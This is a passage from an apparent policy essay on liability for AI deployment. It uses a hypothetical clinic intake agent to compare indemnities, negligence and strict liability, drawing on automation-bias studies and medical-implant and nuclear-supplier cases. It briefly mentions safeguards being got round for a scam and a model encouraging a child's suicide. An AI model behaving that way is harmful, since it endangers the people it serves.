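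The paper compares legal rules rather than contracts, but its results should carry over to a full indemnity from a solvent customer, which turns developer liability into operator liability. De Chiara and colleagues leave out more complex contracts, such as one that ties payment to whether the expert checked. They doubt these would work well, because checking is hard to verify and some laws limit firms' ability to contract out of product liability.

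### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The analysis so far assumes that a person who checks an AI's output will find many of its mistakes. For the clinics, the threshold is 37.5%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues that resembles the clinics' situation. Physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients in which the researchers had planted errors, and caught about a quarter to a third of the errors.

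| Share of errors caught | Yearly risk after review | Expected harm prevented | Net gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (the clinic example) | 1% | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| 37.5% | 2.5% | $150,000 | $0 |
| One third | 2.7% | $133,000 | –$17,000 |
| One quarter | 3% | $100,000 | –$50,000 |

If the nurses did no better than Biro's physicians, a solvent clinic that bore every loss would still be right to pay the occasional claim rather than pay for review.

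Other experiments fall on both sides of the threshold. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The clinics' calculation might therefore justify paying for an experienced reviewer but not an inexperienced one, though the experienced reviewer would also cost more.

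*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which physicians did better. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians chose the right leading diagnosis in 76% of cases, compared with 91% in the group with sound advice. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they were right about 62% of the time on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect how much good advice helped the other group.

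Even a fully attentive reviewer can miss errors in hard cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians working without AI chose the best treatment in 106 of 225 complex decisions, or 47%. A reviewer who would not have found the right answer alone is unlikely to notice a wrong one reliably. Sorting patients into queues is probably easier than managing complex sepsis, so reviewers at the clinics should be able to catch more errors.

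Rare errors are also easier to miss. In experiments on people who label data, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that reviewers missed a larger share of targets when targets were less common. Pooling several people's judgments usually helped. But in one experiment, when only 10% of items were targets, adding judgments raised the miss rate, so a second nurse may not catch what the first misses. De Chiara and colleagues assume the expert's skill at checking stays the same as the AI improves. If skill falls as errors become rarer, operator liability loses its advantage sooner than their model implies.

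Errors were planted in these studies far more often than they would occur in the clinics, which should have made them easier to expect. The setting was artificial in other ways too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that empirical work on oversight is largely controlled studies of made-up verification tasks. Little is known about how well a nurse reviews real transcripts month after month.

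### Whether money makes people check

Liability is supposed to work by raising the cost of a mistake, and several recent experiments raised that cost directly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five of them, with 3,132 participants. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

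In one experiment with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. Among those who could consult the AI, these stakes raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16% and the share of questions they declined to answer from 2% to 8%. They also consulted the AI less often, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. These changes were in the predicted direction but closed only part of the gap with participants who faced the same stakes without the AI, who declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right.

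Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a larger effect on a reasoning test. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, their third experiment gave half of 450 participants a 20-cent bonus and told them immediately whether each response was right. The rejection rate for faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%. The same people received both the money and the feedback, so the result does not separate their effects. A clinic can pay a bonus but can rarely give immediate feedback, because it usually takes time to discover that a patient was in the wrong queue.

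Stakes of a few cents say little about how a firm facing a $10 million claim would behave. The more useful question is how the firm's stake reaches the person who does the reading. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a condition for when a rational person accepts an AI's answer instead of working out her own:

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(human) – *λ* / (*γ* + *β*)

Here *P*(AI) and *P*(human) are the chances that each is right, *λ* is the cost of the effort, *γ* is the reward for a correct answer and *β* is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a nurse would pay $2 to avoid the effort, and a right answer is worth $20 more to her than a wrong one. She will accept the AI's answer even when it is up to 10 percentage points less likely to be right than her own. If a right answer is worth $200 more, she will accept the AI's answer only when it is at most one point less likely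 to be right.

An indemnity raises the clinic's *β* but not the nurse's. The clinic has to pass the incentive on through pay, supervision or more time per transcript, and it can do this badly. Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses on 180 people who classified distorted images with an AI's help. A bonus for solving an image alone, offered only where the AI was unsure, reduced overreliance and improved results. When every image carried a bonus, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy.

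A liable clinic might do better to spend its money on tools. In another randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light rating derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. A clinic that bears the loss has good reason to buy such a tool if it is cheap, and the tool can work without making physicians much more vigilant.

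### What a deployer can find out, and what it can do about it

The clinic can press the developer for a safer model only if it knows which models are safer. Herbosch thinks the law should require developers to give customers clear and accurate information, because informed customers would choose better tools and so reward developers whose tools perform well. But he concedes that a developer cannot fully explain risks it cannot predict. He therefore favours strict liability for developers of highly complex systems such as autonomous vehicles, reduced to the extent that the deployer was careless.

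Customers can learn something about a model from its published documentation. De Chiara and colleagues assume that the public knows a model's general accuracy but not the details of its training data and design. A clinic needs to know how often the model would put a patient with chest pain in the wrong queue when used with the clinic's own software and questions, and it cannot learn that from a general accuracy score.

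Deployers find it even harder to learn about a system when they buy it through an integrator. Cen and colleagues describe earlier work on an "accountability horizon", the point in a supply chain beyond which a firm sees little because it has no contract with anyone there. A clinic that buys from an integrator, for example, may never deal with the developer. Integrators have a similar problem with model providers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that, under the EU's AI Act, firms that build on a general-purpose model depend on its provider for assurances about the model's behaviour and information about its limits.

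Customers respond to the errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, an experiment with 577 people, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) set an AI's error rate on diagram tasks at 10%, 30% or 50%. People used the AI less after seeing more errors. But a clinic facing a 4% yearly chance of a serious error would wait 25 years on average to see one. It would learn more from the smaller mistakes that the nurse catches, so review also has some value as a source of information. A clinic gets that information only if it reviews, and it would still need figures from other clinics to know whether its model was worse than the alternatives.

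If the clinic concluded that an AI model was risky, it could refuse the developer's standard terms, but it probably could not negotiate a lower fee or a narrower indemnity. De Chiara and colleagues assume take-it-or-leave-it offers of this kind. In their economic model, safety suffers because customers cannot observe the AI's accuracy, rather than because they have weak bargaining power. The developer sets the price high enough to capture the whole benefit of the deal, so it wants that benefit to be as large as possible. If customers could observe accuracy, the developer would invest the right amount even if they bore all the liability.

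The model also implies that a developer with a very accurate system should want to cover its customers' losses. Customers would understand that this promise gives the developer a reason to invest, so it could charge them more. De Chiara and colleagues interpret Microsoft's promise to defend paying customers against copyright claims in roughly this way. Anthropic and OpenAI make similar promises about copyright but none about injuries.

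One explanation, which fits the model, is that human checking still matters too much in the uses that can injure people, and a developer that covered injuries would lose that checking. Another, which does not fit, is that clinics give the indemnity little thought when they sign. In that case, a developer could not charge them more for removing it, and the indemnity would not make them more careful. If the first explanation is right, developers would be expected to start covering injuries in uses where their models no longer need a human reviewer.

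## When liability reduces how much AI is deployed

Even with human review, the intake agent has a 1% yearly risk of a serious error. The clinic can reduce this remaining risk only by using the agent less, so liability for it mainly affects the clinic's activity level. We continue to assume that each clinic can pay any claim in full.

### Why careful firms do too much under negligence

In his 1980 article, Shavell put the argument into a short model. An injurer chooses a level of care *x* and a level of activity *y*. Each unit of activity causes expected accident losses of *l*(*x*), which fall as care rises. The injurer's own benefit, after he has paid for care, is *a*(*x*, *y*). Society gains that benefit and loses whatever the accidents cost:

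*W* = *a*(*x*, *y*) – *y* × *l*(*x*)

Under strict liability the injurer pays for every accident, so his gain equals *W*, and the care and activity levels that are best for him are also best for society.

Under negligence, a careful injurer considers only *a*, so he adds activity until one more unit is worth nothing to him. He should stop earlier, when one more unit is worth no more than its expected harm, *l*(*x*).

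For a business, the same thing happens through prices. A strictly liable taxi firm has to include the cost of injuries to pedestrians in its fares, so people take fewer taxis. Under a negligence rule, a careful taxi firm doesn't pay for those injuries, so competition keeps its fares too low and people take too many rides.

Courts could in theory treat too much activity as a kind of carelessness. Shavell thinks they mostly avoid this because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. Courts can compensate a little by requiring more care than would otherwise be justified, which makes the activity less attractive. For the clinics, that might mean requiring a second reviewer, but Clinic A would have to pay for one too, even though its use of the agent is clearly worthwhile.

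Victims can sometimes avoid accidents too, for example by walking less. Shavell proves that no liability rule then leads both sides to choose the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss to do so. Strict liability is the better choice when limiting injurers' activity matters more than limiting victims'. This is true of the intake agent, because people with chest pain shouldn't be discouraged from visiting clinics.

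Shavell also assumes that the parties do not contract around the liability rule, as they do when they agree to an indemnity. American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) criticises this restriction in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. The restriction does not apply to contracts, so a clinic can promise to pay for the errors of software that every other clinic in town also uses.

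### Which clinics would stop

When a clinic uses the agent with review, the total cost is $250,000 a year, of which $150,000 is for review and $100,000 is the remaining expected harm. Under negligence, the clinic pays only for the review. Patients bear the other $100,000 unless they can successfully sue the developer.

The table assumes that the licence fee just covers the developer's cost of serving a clinic, and that nobody outside the clinic benefits from the agent.

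| Clinic | Value of the agent, after the fee | Clinic's gain under negligence | Clinic's gain under strict liability | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600,000 | $450,000 | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| B | $300,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| C | $200,000 | $50,000 | –$50,000 | –$50,000 |

All three clinics deploy the agent under negligence. Clinic C gains $50,000 by exposing other people to $100,000 of expected harm, a net loss of $50,000. Under strict liability, Clinic C gives up the agent, and the total net gain across the clinics rises from $350,000 to $400,000. Expected harm falls by a third, although Clinics A and B are no more careful.

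Strict liability can also change how a clinic uses an agent it keeps. Suppose Clinic A gains $10,000 a year from running the agent at night, when patients are sicker, and night use accounts for $20,000 of the remaining expected harm. Under negligence, the clinic would leave the agent on at night unless a court counted night use as careless. Under strict liability, it would switch the agent off at night.

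Whether an indemnity has these effects depends on who would otherwise pay. If no firm is liable for the errors that a careful reviewer misses, the developer has no loss to pass on, and Clinic C deploys as it would under negligence. If the developer is liable, it might raise its fee to cover the risk, and a $100,000 increase would stop Clinic C from deploying even without an indemnity.

The indemnity makes a difference when the developer's price does not reflect each customer's risk. Suppose one customer in ten is a clinic and the rest are florists, whose use of the model can hurt nobody. A developer that bore the risk and charged everyone the same would add $10,000 to the price of each licence. Clinic C would then deploy the agent and gain $40,000, while a florist who valued the model at $5,000 more than the old fee would give it up. With an indemnity, the florist pays nothing extra and Clinic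 C faces the full $100,000. This seems to us the strongest argument for using contracts to control deployment.

A developer could get a similar result by offering different terms to different customers. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposed in 2025 that AI systems could negotiate such contracts quickly, with the seller sharing more risk with a florist than with a hospital. His proposal goes further than an indemnity because it would shield AI companies from tort claims in return.

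### When the reduction goes too far

The calculation changes if people who pay the clinic nothing also benefit from the agent. Suppose each deployment is worth $80,000 a year to others, perhaps because a nearby emergency department gets fewer unnecessary visits. Clinic C's use of the agent now brings society a net benefit of $30,000 a year. But the clinic still expects to lose $50,000 a year under strict liability, so it stops using the agent.

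Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One of his central objections to strict liability is that it can reduce deployment, because a strictly liable firm bears all the costs of its activity but receives only some of the benefits. He thinks the problem is especially serious for general-purpose models because so many of their uses help people who are not paying for them. He gives the example of vaccines, where he thinks liability has probably driven some socially valuable products from the market or reduced their production.

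Negligence errs in the other direction, by allowing too much deployment. With $80,000 of outside benefits, a clinic should deploy the agent if it is worth more than $170,000 to the clinic itself. The threshold is $250,000 under strict liability and $150,000 under negligence, so negligence comes closer. If the outside benefits were $20,000, the right threshold would be $230,000 and strict liability would be closer. In this example, with clinics' valuations spread evenly, negligence becomes the better rule once the outside benefits exceed $50,000, or half the remaining expected harm.

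The typical size of these benefits is partly an empirical question. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, argues that AI developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of better AI while third parties bear most of the risk. If he is right, the $80,000 figure is too high for a typical deployment. It may still be about right in medicine, where a faster diagnosis can substantially benefit a patient's family and employer.

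Economists' standard answer to benefits of this kind is to pay for them. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell argues that the right response in principle is strict liability combined with subsidies. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, agrees, and calls letting developers impose risks on others a poorly targeted subsidy. A payment of $80,000 to each clinic that deployed the agent would turn Clinic C's expected loss of $50,000 into a gain of $30,000. A clinic that valued the agent at only $100,000 would still not deploy it, as it should.

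Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such a scheme well. A general subsidy gets the product released, but it does not change what the firm gains or loses from each action the product takes. A developer that pays for every overdose would still train its model to say less about medicines than patients need to know. Similarly, Clinic C could collect its $80,000 and then use the agent only for patients with colds. A subsidy that rewarded each useful action would solve this, but officials would have to know a great deal to design it. Until a legislature creates one, he argues, courts should choose their rule as if no subsidy exists.

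That is a good reason for a court to hesitate before imposing strict liability on a whole activity. It is a weaker objection to strict liability in a contract, because a clinic can decline to sign, whereas a court's ruling binds everyone. But a clinic that declines may have to go without the agent, and then the people who would have benefited lose out in the same way.

### The risks of the old method

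The example assumes that intake without AI is free of this kind of error, which overestimates how reliable people are. Suppose instead that a clinic's staff, working without the agent, have a 1.5% yearly chance of making the same $10 million mistake, and that the clinic owes nothing for it if they were careful. Using the agent with review lowers the risk to 1%, preventing $50,000 of expected harm a year. But if the clinic is strictly liable only for AI errors, its expected damages rise by $100,000 a year even though its patients are safer. Clinic C would reject the agent, although using it would benefit society by $100,000 a year.

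Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, finds a related problem in American product liability. Developers write safety goals into AI systems as outcomes to prevent, such as "do not crash". Any crash then departs from what the developer intended, so it can count as a malfunction however good the design was. Geistfeld calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax" on measures that reduce harm.

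An indemnity for AI errors can work like such a tax, because the clinic signs one for the agent but not for its receptionists. The size of the effect depends on how the agent's errors compare with those of the staff it replaces, which will vary by clinic.

### Fear of large losses and mistakes by courts

The clinics have so far cared only about averages. Clinic B gains an average of $50,000 a year under strict liability, but it comes out $150,000 ahead in 99 years out of 100 and loses $9.85 million in the other. An owner who would pay more than $50,000 a year, on top of the expected loss, to avoid that risk will give up the agent. Society then loses a worthwhile deployment because the risk falls on someone who cannot easily bear it.

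A developer can bear this risk more easily. If it served 1,000 clinics and their errors were unrelated, it would expect about ten errors a year, usually between four and sixteen, and could budget around $100 million for them. Shavell mentions better risk sharing as one possible reason why American courts made manufacturers more strictly liable. An indemnity moves the risk the other way, from the developer with a thousand customers to the clinic with one agent. The developer's advantage is smaller if one faulty update could cause errors at hundreds of clinics on the same day.

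Cautious clinic owners who can't buy insurance at a fair price will deploy less AI than they should, and an indemnity makes that worse. Clinics that can buy such insurance can avoid much of this problem.

Courts also make mistakes under either rule. Weil argues that strict liability is easier to apply because nobody has to decide what reasonable care requires in a highly technical field. But a court still has to decide what caused the injury and how much to award. The cause may be unclear, because a patient who waited in the wrong queue might have had the same heart attack in the right one. If wrong verdicts and legal fees raised Clinic B's expected bill from $100,000 to over $150,000, the clinic would stop using the agent. An indemnity that covers the developer's defence costs, even when the claimant loses, makes this more likely.

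Under negligence, a court may wrongly find that a careful clinic was careless. If that happened after half of all errors, Clinic C would expect to pay $50,000 a year and its gain from the agent would disappear. Negligence would then discourage deployment almost as strongly as strict liability does. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence can be too strong a deterrent for this reason. He proposes that judges dismiss weak claims early, for example by ruling that the defendant owed no duty in that kind of case.

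Such rulings protect a clinic from a patient's claim against it, and they may end a claim against the developer. But a clinic that has signed a general indemnity may still owe the developer the cost of getting that second claim dismissed.

### Whether negligence can reach the decision to deploy

So far we have assumed that a court applying negligence never considers whether a clinic should have used the agent at all. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether this is true. Their dispute concerns companies that release powerful models, but it matters for deployers too.

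Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, imagines running someone over in his SUV. A court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. He expects courts to treat AI companies the same way. A developer that does all the standard testing is unlikely to be liable when someone gets round its safeguards and runs a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail.

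*The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) predicts, by the same argument, that courts will ask whether a company used well-established safety techniques, not whether it was reasonable to build the system given how little anyone knew about making it safe. Weil therefore wants strict liability for advanced AI, as there is for blasting with dynamite. It would slow deployment only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, which is when he thinks deployment should slow.

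Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that serious risk can remain even when everyone takes reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. Part of its justification is that no deployer could absorb a loss that large.

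Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil goes further, arguing that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In those cases, Weil writes, a court has no reasonable precaution to point to, so negligence "has no purchase". Ramakrishnan thinks, for several reasons, that this misdescribes the law.

He first considers the distinction between care and activity, which he thinks is partly a matter of wording. Releasing a model that still has a serious flaw could count as too much activity, or as a lack of care in how the company releases models. If anything, he finds the second description more natural.

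He also discusses cases in which courts did judge the activity itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball hit out of a ground, Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played there without substantial risk, it should not be played there at all.

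Ramakrishnan admits that judges often refuse to question ordinary activities such as driving. He attributes this to social custom, under which people accept a pointless drive but not the release of a dangerous AI system. A company would probably not impress a jury by saying that nobody could have prevented its model from encouraging a child's suicide. In the cases he found about a model's dangerous behaviour, no AI developer tried this defence, and developers instead said that they had taken reasonable precautions.

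He also objects to limiting strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" abilities. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify, but it is unclear whether one that finds flaws in complicated code should. Finding flaws can help defenders more than attackers, so a judge would have to weigh risks against benefits, much as in a negligence case.

Ramakrishnan seems to us to have the better argument about the worst releases. A court does not need detailed figures to see that a product is too dangerous for anyone. Shavell himself expected courts to rule on activity levels when they could easily determine the right level.

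The agent is worth its risk at Clinics A and B, but at Clinic C its expected harm slightly exceeds its value, by $50,000 a year. To discover this, a court would have to compare what the agent was worth to that clinic with the harm that a careful reviewer would miss. None of Ramakrishnan's examples suggests that courts would try. Negligence liability may therefore stop a developer's reckless release but still allow many small deployments that do slightly more harm than good. Strict liability, including the contractual kind, can stop those too, because the clinic knows what the agent is worth to it and a court doesn't have to work that out.

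### What happened when suppliers became liable

Evidence from outside AI suggests that the largest effect on deployment can come from suppliers leaving a market. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied American medical implants after 1990. Large chemical companies such as DuPont and Dow sold the polymers and silicone used in many implants, and such suppliers told implant makers that testing the finished devices was not the supplier's responsibility.

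Vitek, the leading maker of implants for the jaw joint, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after widespread problems with the implants. Many patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits after a leading maker of breast implants went bankrupt. More and more suppliers then stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants.

Galasso and Luo studied US medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They identified implant technologies from the patent text and compared them with other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants so that their result would not simply reflect the failure of those two products. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting of other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers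 withdrew.

Implant patenting might also have fallen because customers lost faith in implants or because implant makers feared being sued themselves. To separate these explanations, Galasso and Luo compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which faced similar demand and similar lawsuits but could more easily buy polymers from foreign suppliers. American firms' implant patenting fell significantly relative to that of foreign firms. The US Food and Drug Administration also approved fewer new implants, so the decline affected products reaching the market as well as early ideas. The suppliers' own polymer patenting did not fall, even at DuPont, which had many other customers.

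In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers from liability unless they helped design or produce the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo present the recovery as an illustration rather than a precise estimate of the law's effect. They estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but this leaves out any injuries those devices would have caused.

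They suggest that the same could happen with AI, because its harms are hard to predict and many of the firms that build on it are small enough to go bankrupt. A developer that earned $60,000 from a clinic and expected to pay $100,000 in damages would have a reason to leave the market. If it did, society would lose the $400,000 a year that Clinics A and B gain from the agent, which is eight times what society saves when Clinic C stops using it.

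An indemnity that persuades the developer to stay could therefore increase deployment overall, even though it drives Clinic C away. But the implant suppliers' experience shows that a private arrangement may give a supplier little protection. What DuPont had told Vitek did not bind patients, and an indemnity from a bankrupt Vitek would have been worth little. Congress could remove the patients' claims against suppliers, which no contract between the firms could do.

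A second study by Galasso and Luo, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, combined data on lawsuits with data on new products from leading medical device firms. After a lawsuit, the sued firm and others in the same device category became less likely to introduce new products. The decline did not spread to other categories. The firms' patenting did not slow, so they apparently kept inventing but became more cautious about what they sold.

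Nuclear power in India is another example. Many countries place liability for a nuclear accident on the plant's operator and protect its suppliers. India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 instead allowed an operator that had paid compensation to recover money from a supplier of defective equipment. American reactor makers had hoped to sell to India but built nothing there in the years that followed. In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the Act, and an operator can now generally recover from a supplier only if their contract provides for it.

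The Indian case is weaker evidence than the implant study, because high costs and local opposition also held back reactors there. Removing liability may not be enough to get reactors built. The United States has capped nuclear operators' liability since 1957, but Weil observes that the accompanying regulations, which Congress strengthened in 1974, have almost entirely stifled nuclear development there.

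### What happened when users became liable

DuPont and the reactor makers were suppliers, like AI developers. A clinic that deploys an agent is more like a doctor who chooses a medical device, and the evidence about doctors suggests a different conclusion.

Earlier research by Galasso and Luo, summarised in their implant study, found that medical device patenting fell significantly in American states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. Their explanation is that liable doctors avoid risky devices but are keener to buy devices that prevent injuries, and the second effect was larger. Liability for clinics could similarly reduce the use of risky intake agents while increasing demand for safer agents and better review tools. This depends on buyers being able to tell which products are safer, and a doctor choosing a tested device probably has more evidence to judge by than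 a clinic choosing an AI agent.

Galasso and Luo also describe work by Helland and colleagues (2018) on drug companies and the doctors who prescribe their drugs. If a company has to charge the same price everywhere, making it more liable in one small state can increase sales of a harmful drug there, because the state's doctors bear less of the risk and the price hardly changes. Helland and colleagues tested this idea on doctors' prescriptions after states shifted liability towards drug companies. Clinic C is in the same position as those doctors when the developer bears the risk and spreads its cost over the florists.

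Much of the debate about AI itself rests on opinion. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2025 that "you cannot deploy these intelligences unless and until there's someone indemnifying" them. Ball quotes him in Hyperdimensional to support the view that liability is a major obstacle for AI, and adds that COVID-19 vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media all benefited from legal limits on liability. But these examples are all successes, so they don't show how many technologies did well without such limits or failed despite them.

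Weil thinks the fear of lost innovation is overstated. He argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, companies will still have strong reasons to invest even if they must pay for the harm it causes. Clinic A fits his view, since it would gain $350,000 a year even under strict liability. His argument is weaker for clinics with smaller gains, or for a developer that can avoid a risky market and sell to everyone else.

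Nadella's remark is also compatible with the opposite conclusion, that indemnities increase deployment. If AI cannot spread until someone agrees to bear the loss, a deployer's promise to bear it removes an obstacle. Mack's figures at least show that many customers accept liability caps, although they leave out customers who read the contract and decided not to buy.

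## What happens when the deployer cannot pay

The clinics in the earlier examples could pay any claim in full. A clinic with only $3 million and no insurance can lose no more than $3 million, even if it owes a patient $10 million. A promise to cover every loss therefore gives it much less reason to review the agent's work or to stop using the agent.

### How limited assets change a clinic's decisions

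*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis of judgment-proof firms. Shavell applies the term to any injurer that cannot pay in full, even one that can pay most of what it owes. Such an injurer counts a harm only up to the value of its assets. If it has $30,000, it loses the same amount whether it owes $30,000 or $100,000 for an accident.

In his model, an injurer spends *x* on care, which lowers the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident causes harm *h*, society wants to keep this sum as low as possible:

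*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

A strictly liable injurer whose assets *w* are less than *h* minimises a different sum:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*w*

An injurer that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes gains less from each reduction in risk than its victims do, so it takes too little care. It also bears less than the full cost of the activity, so it does too much of it. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses and then spend too little on the plant's safety.

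Suppose each of the three clinics has $3 million in assets, no insurance, and liability for every error. Without review, a clinic expects to pay $120,000 a year (4% of $3 million). With review, it expects to pay $30,000 in damages and $150,000 for the review, or $180,000 in total. Each clinic therefore skips the review, and even Clinic C finds the agent worth having at $120,000 a year.

| Clinic | Clinic's gain with $3 million in assets | Society's gain | Society's gain if the clinic could pay in full |
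|---|---|---|---|
| A | $480,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| B | $180,000 | –$100,000 | $50,000 |
| C | $80,000 | –$200,000 | $0 (does not deploy) |
| Total | $740,000 | –$100,000 | $400,000 |

The clinics gain $740,000 a year, but their patients bear $840,000 of expected harm that nobody will compensate. The liability rule therefore produces a net loss of $100,000 instead of the earlier net benefit of $400,000.

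However, a clinic can have less than $10 million and still make the right choices. Review lowers the yearly risk by three percentage points, so paying $150,000 for it is worthwhile for any clinic with more than $5 million to lose. Above that threshold, Clinic C also gives up the agent, because its expected costs exceed $200,000 with or without review. A clinic with $6 million is judgment-proof in Shavell's sense but behaves like one with $10 million, although an injured patient would still be left $4 million short.

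The sharp change at $5 million comes from treating review as all or nothing. In Shavell's model, where an injurer can choose any amount of care, care rises gradually with assets. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral injurer takes efficient care only when its assets cover the harm.

Shavell also treats care as effort, which does not use up money. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) considers care that costs money, such as a nurse's time. Each dollar a poor clinic spends on review reduces what a patient can collect from it, so review costs the clinic slightly less than it appears to. This can lead a strictly liable injurer to spend too much on care. For the clinics the effect is small, lowering the point at which review pays from $5 million to $4.95 million.

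Legal costs matter more for the poorest firms. Miceli and Segerson assume that a defendant pays its own lawyers before the victim receives anything. If each side's costs came to $250,000, no patient would gain by suing a clinic with less than $500,000. Such a clinic would have no financial reason to take any care.

### Making the developer pay the shortfall

If the clinic cannot pay the whole loss, the law could make the developer pay the rest. This is *residual liability*, and it is the subject of Hay and Spier's second result. Their first result was that users who can pay should bear the whole loss. For users who cannot, they divide the damages *d* as follows:

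- The user pays *d* or all of its assets *w*, whichever is less.
- The manufacturer pays whatever remains.

With a $10 million harm and a $3 million clinic, the clinic pays $3 million and the developer $7 million.

Hay and Spier prove that this is the best of all strict liability rules if users have the same assets and are equally likely to cause harm. Users still take too little care, because no rule can make them lose more than they have. But the price of the product now covers the expected shortfall, so people buy it only if they value it at least as much as it costs society. Manufacturers also add every safety feature that prevents more harm than it costs, since they and their customers bear the entire loss between them. The three clinics fit these assumptions because they differ only in how much they value the agent.

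Suppose the developer can build an automatic check into the agent for $80,000 a year per clinic. The check lowers the yearly risk of an error from 4% to 2% without any human review, which prevents $200,000 of expected harm. A clinic with $3 million would save only $60,000 in expected damages, so it would not pay for the check. A developer that owes the other $7 million would save $140,000, so it would build the check in.

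The developer's yearly fee then rises by $220,000, of which $80,000 pays for the check and $140,000 covers the remaining expected shortfall. The clinic also expects to pay $60,000 in damages, so the agent costs it $280,000 a year on top of the old fee. Clinic A still gains $320,000 and Clinic B gains $20,000, but Clinic C stops using the agent. The total value is $340,000, compared with a loss of $100,000 when the developer owed nothing.

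Most of this improvement comes from the higher price. Without the check, the developer would have to raise its fee by $280,000 to cover the shortfall, and only Clinic A would deploy the agent. That alone would turn the loss of $100,000 into a gain of $200,000. The check adds another $140,000, partly by making the agent worthwhile for Clinic B again. The result is still $60,000 less than solvent clinics achieve, because the check is less effective per dollar than a nurse's review.

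Residual liability also gives the developer a reason to do testing that customers cannot see. De Chiara and colleagues found that a developer that owes nothing will not invest in hidden improvements. Here the developer would save more than the check costs, so it would build the check in even if no clinic could tell. This holds as long as the shortfall exceeds $4 million.

A clinic with $6 million reviews the agent's work because review reduces the damages it expects to pay by $180,000. If the developer paid all damages, the clinic would stop reviewing. Hay and Spier therefore make the user pay first. They also compare residual liability with taxes and compulsory insurance for users. Taxes or compulsory insurance could reduce sales to the right level, but neither would by itself lead manufacturers to design safer products.

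### When customers differ in harm or wealth

The result weakens if some customers are much more dangerous than others and the seller cannot tell them apart. Hay and Spier give an example in which a product costs $10 to make and no user can pay damages. Of every 100 buyers, 99 cause no harm and value the product at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. Everyone should buy it, for a total gain of $296.02.

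With residual liability, the seller has to add $3 to the price to cover the average harm. At $13, the 99 harmless buyers leave. The seller is left with only the dangerous buyer and has to charge $310, so the total gain falls to one cent. Society would do better here if the seller owed nothing, even though the victim would get no compensation.

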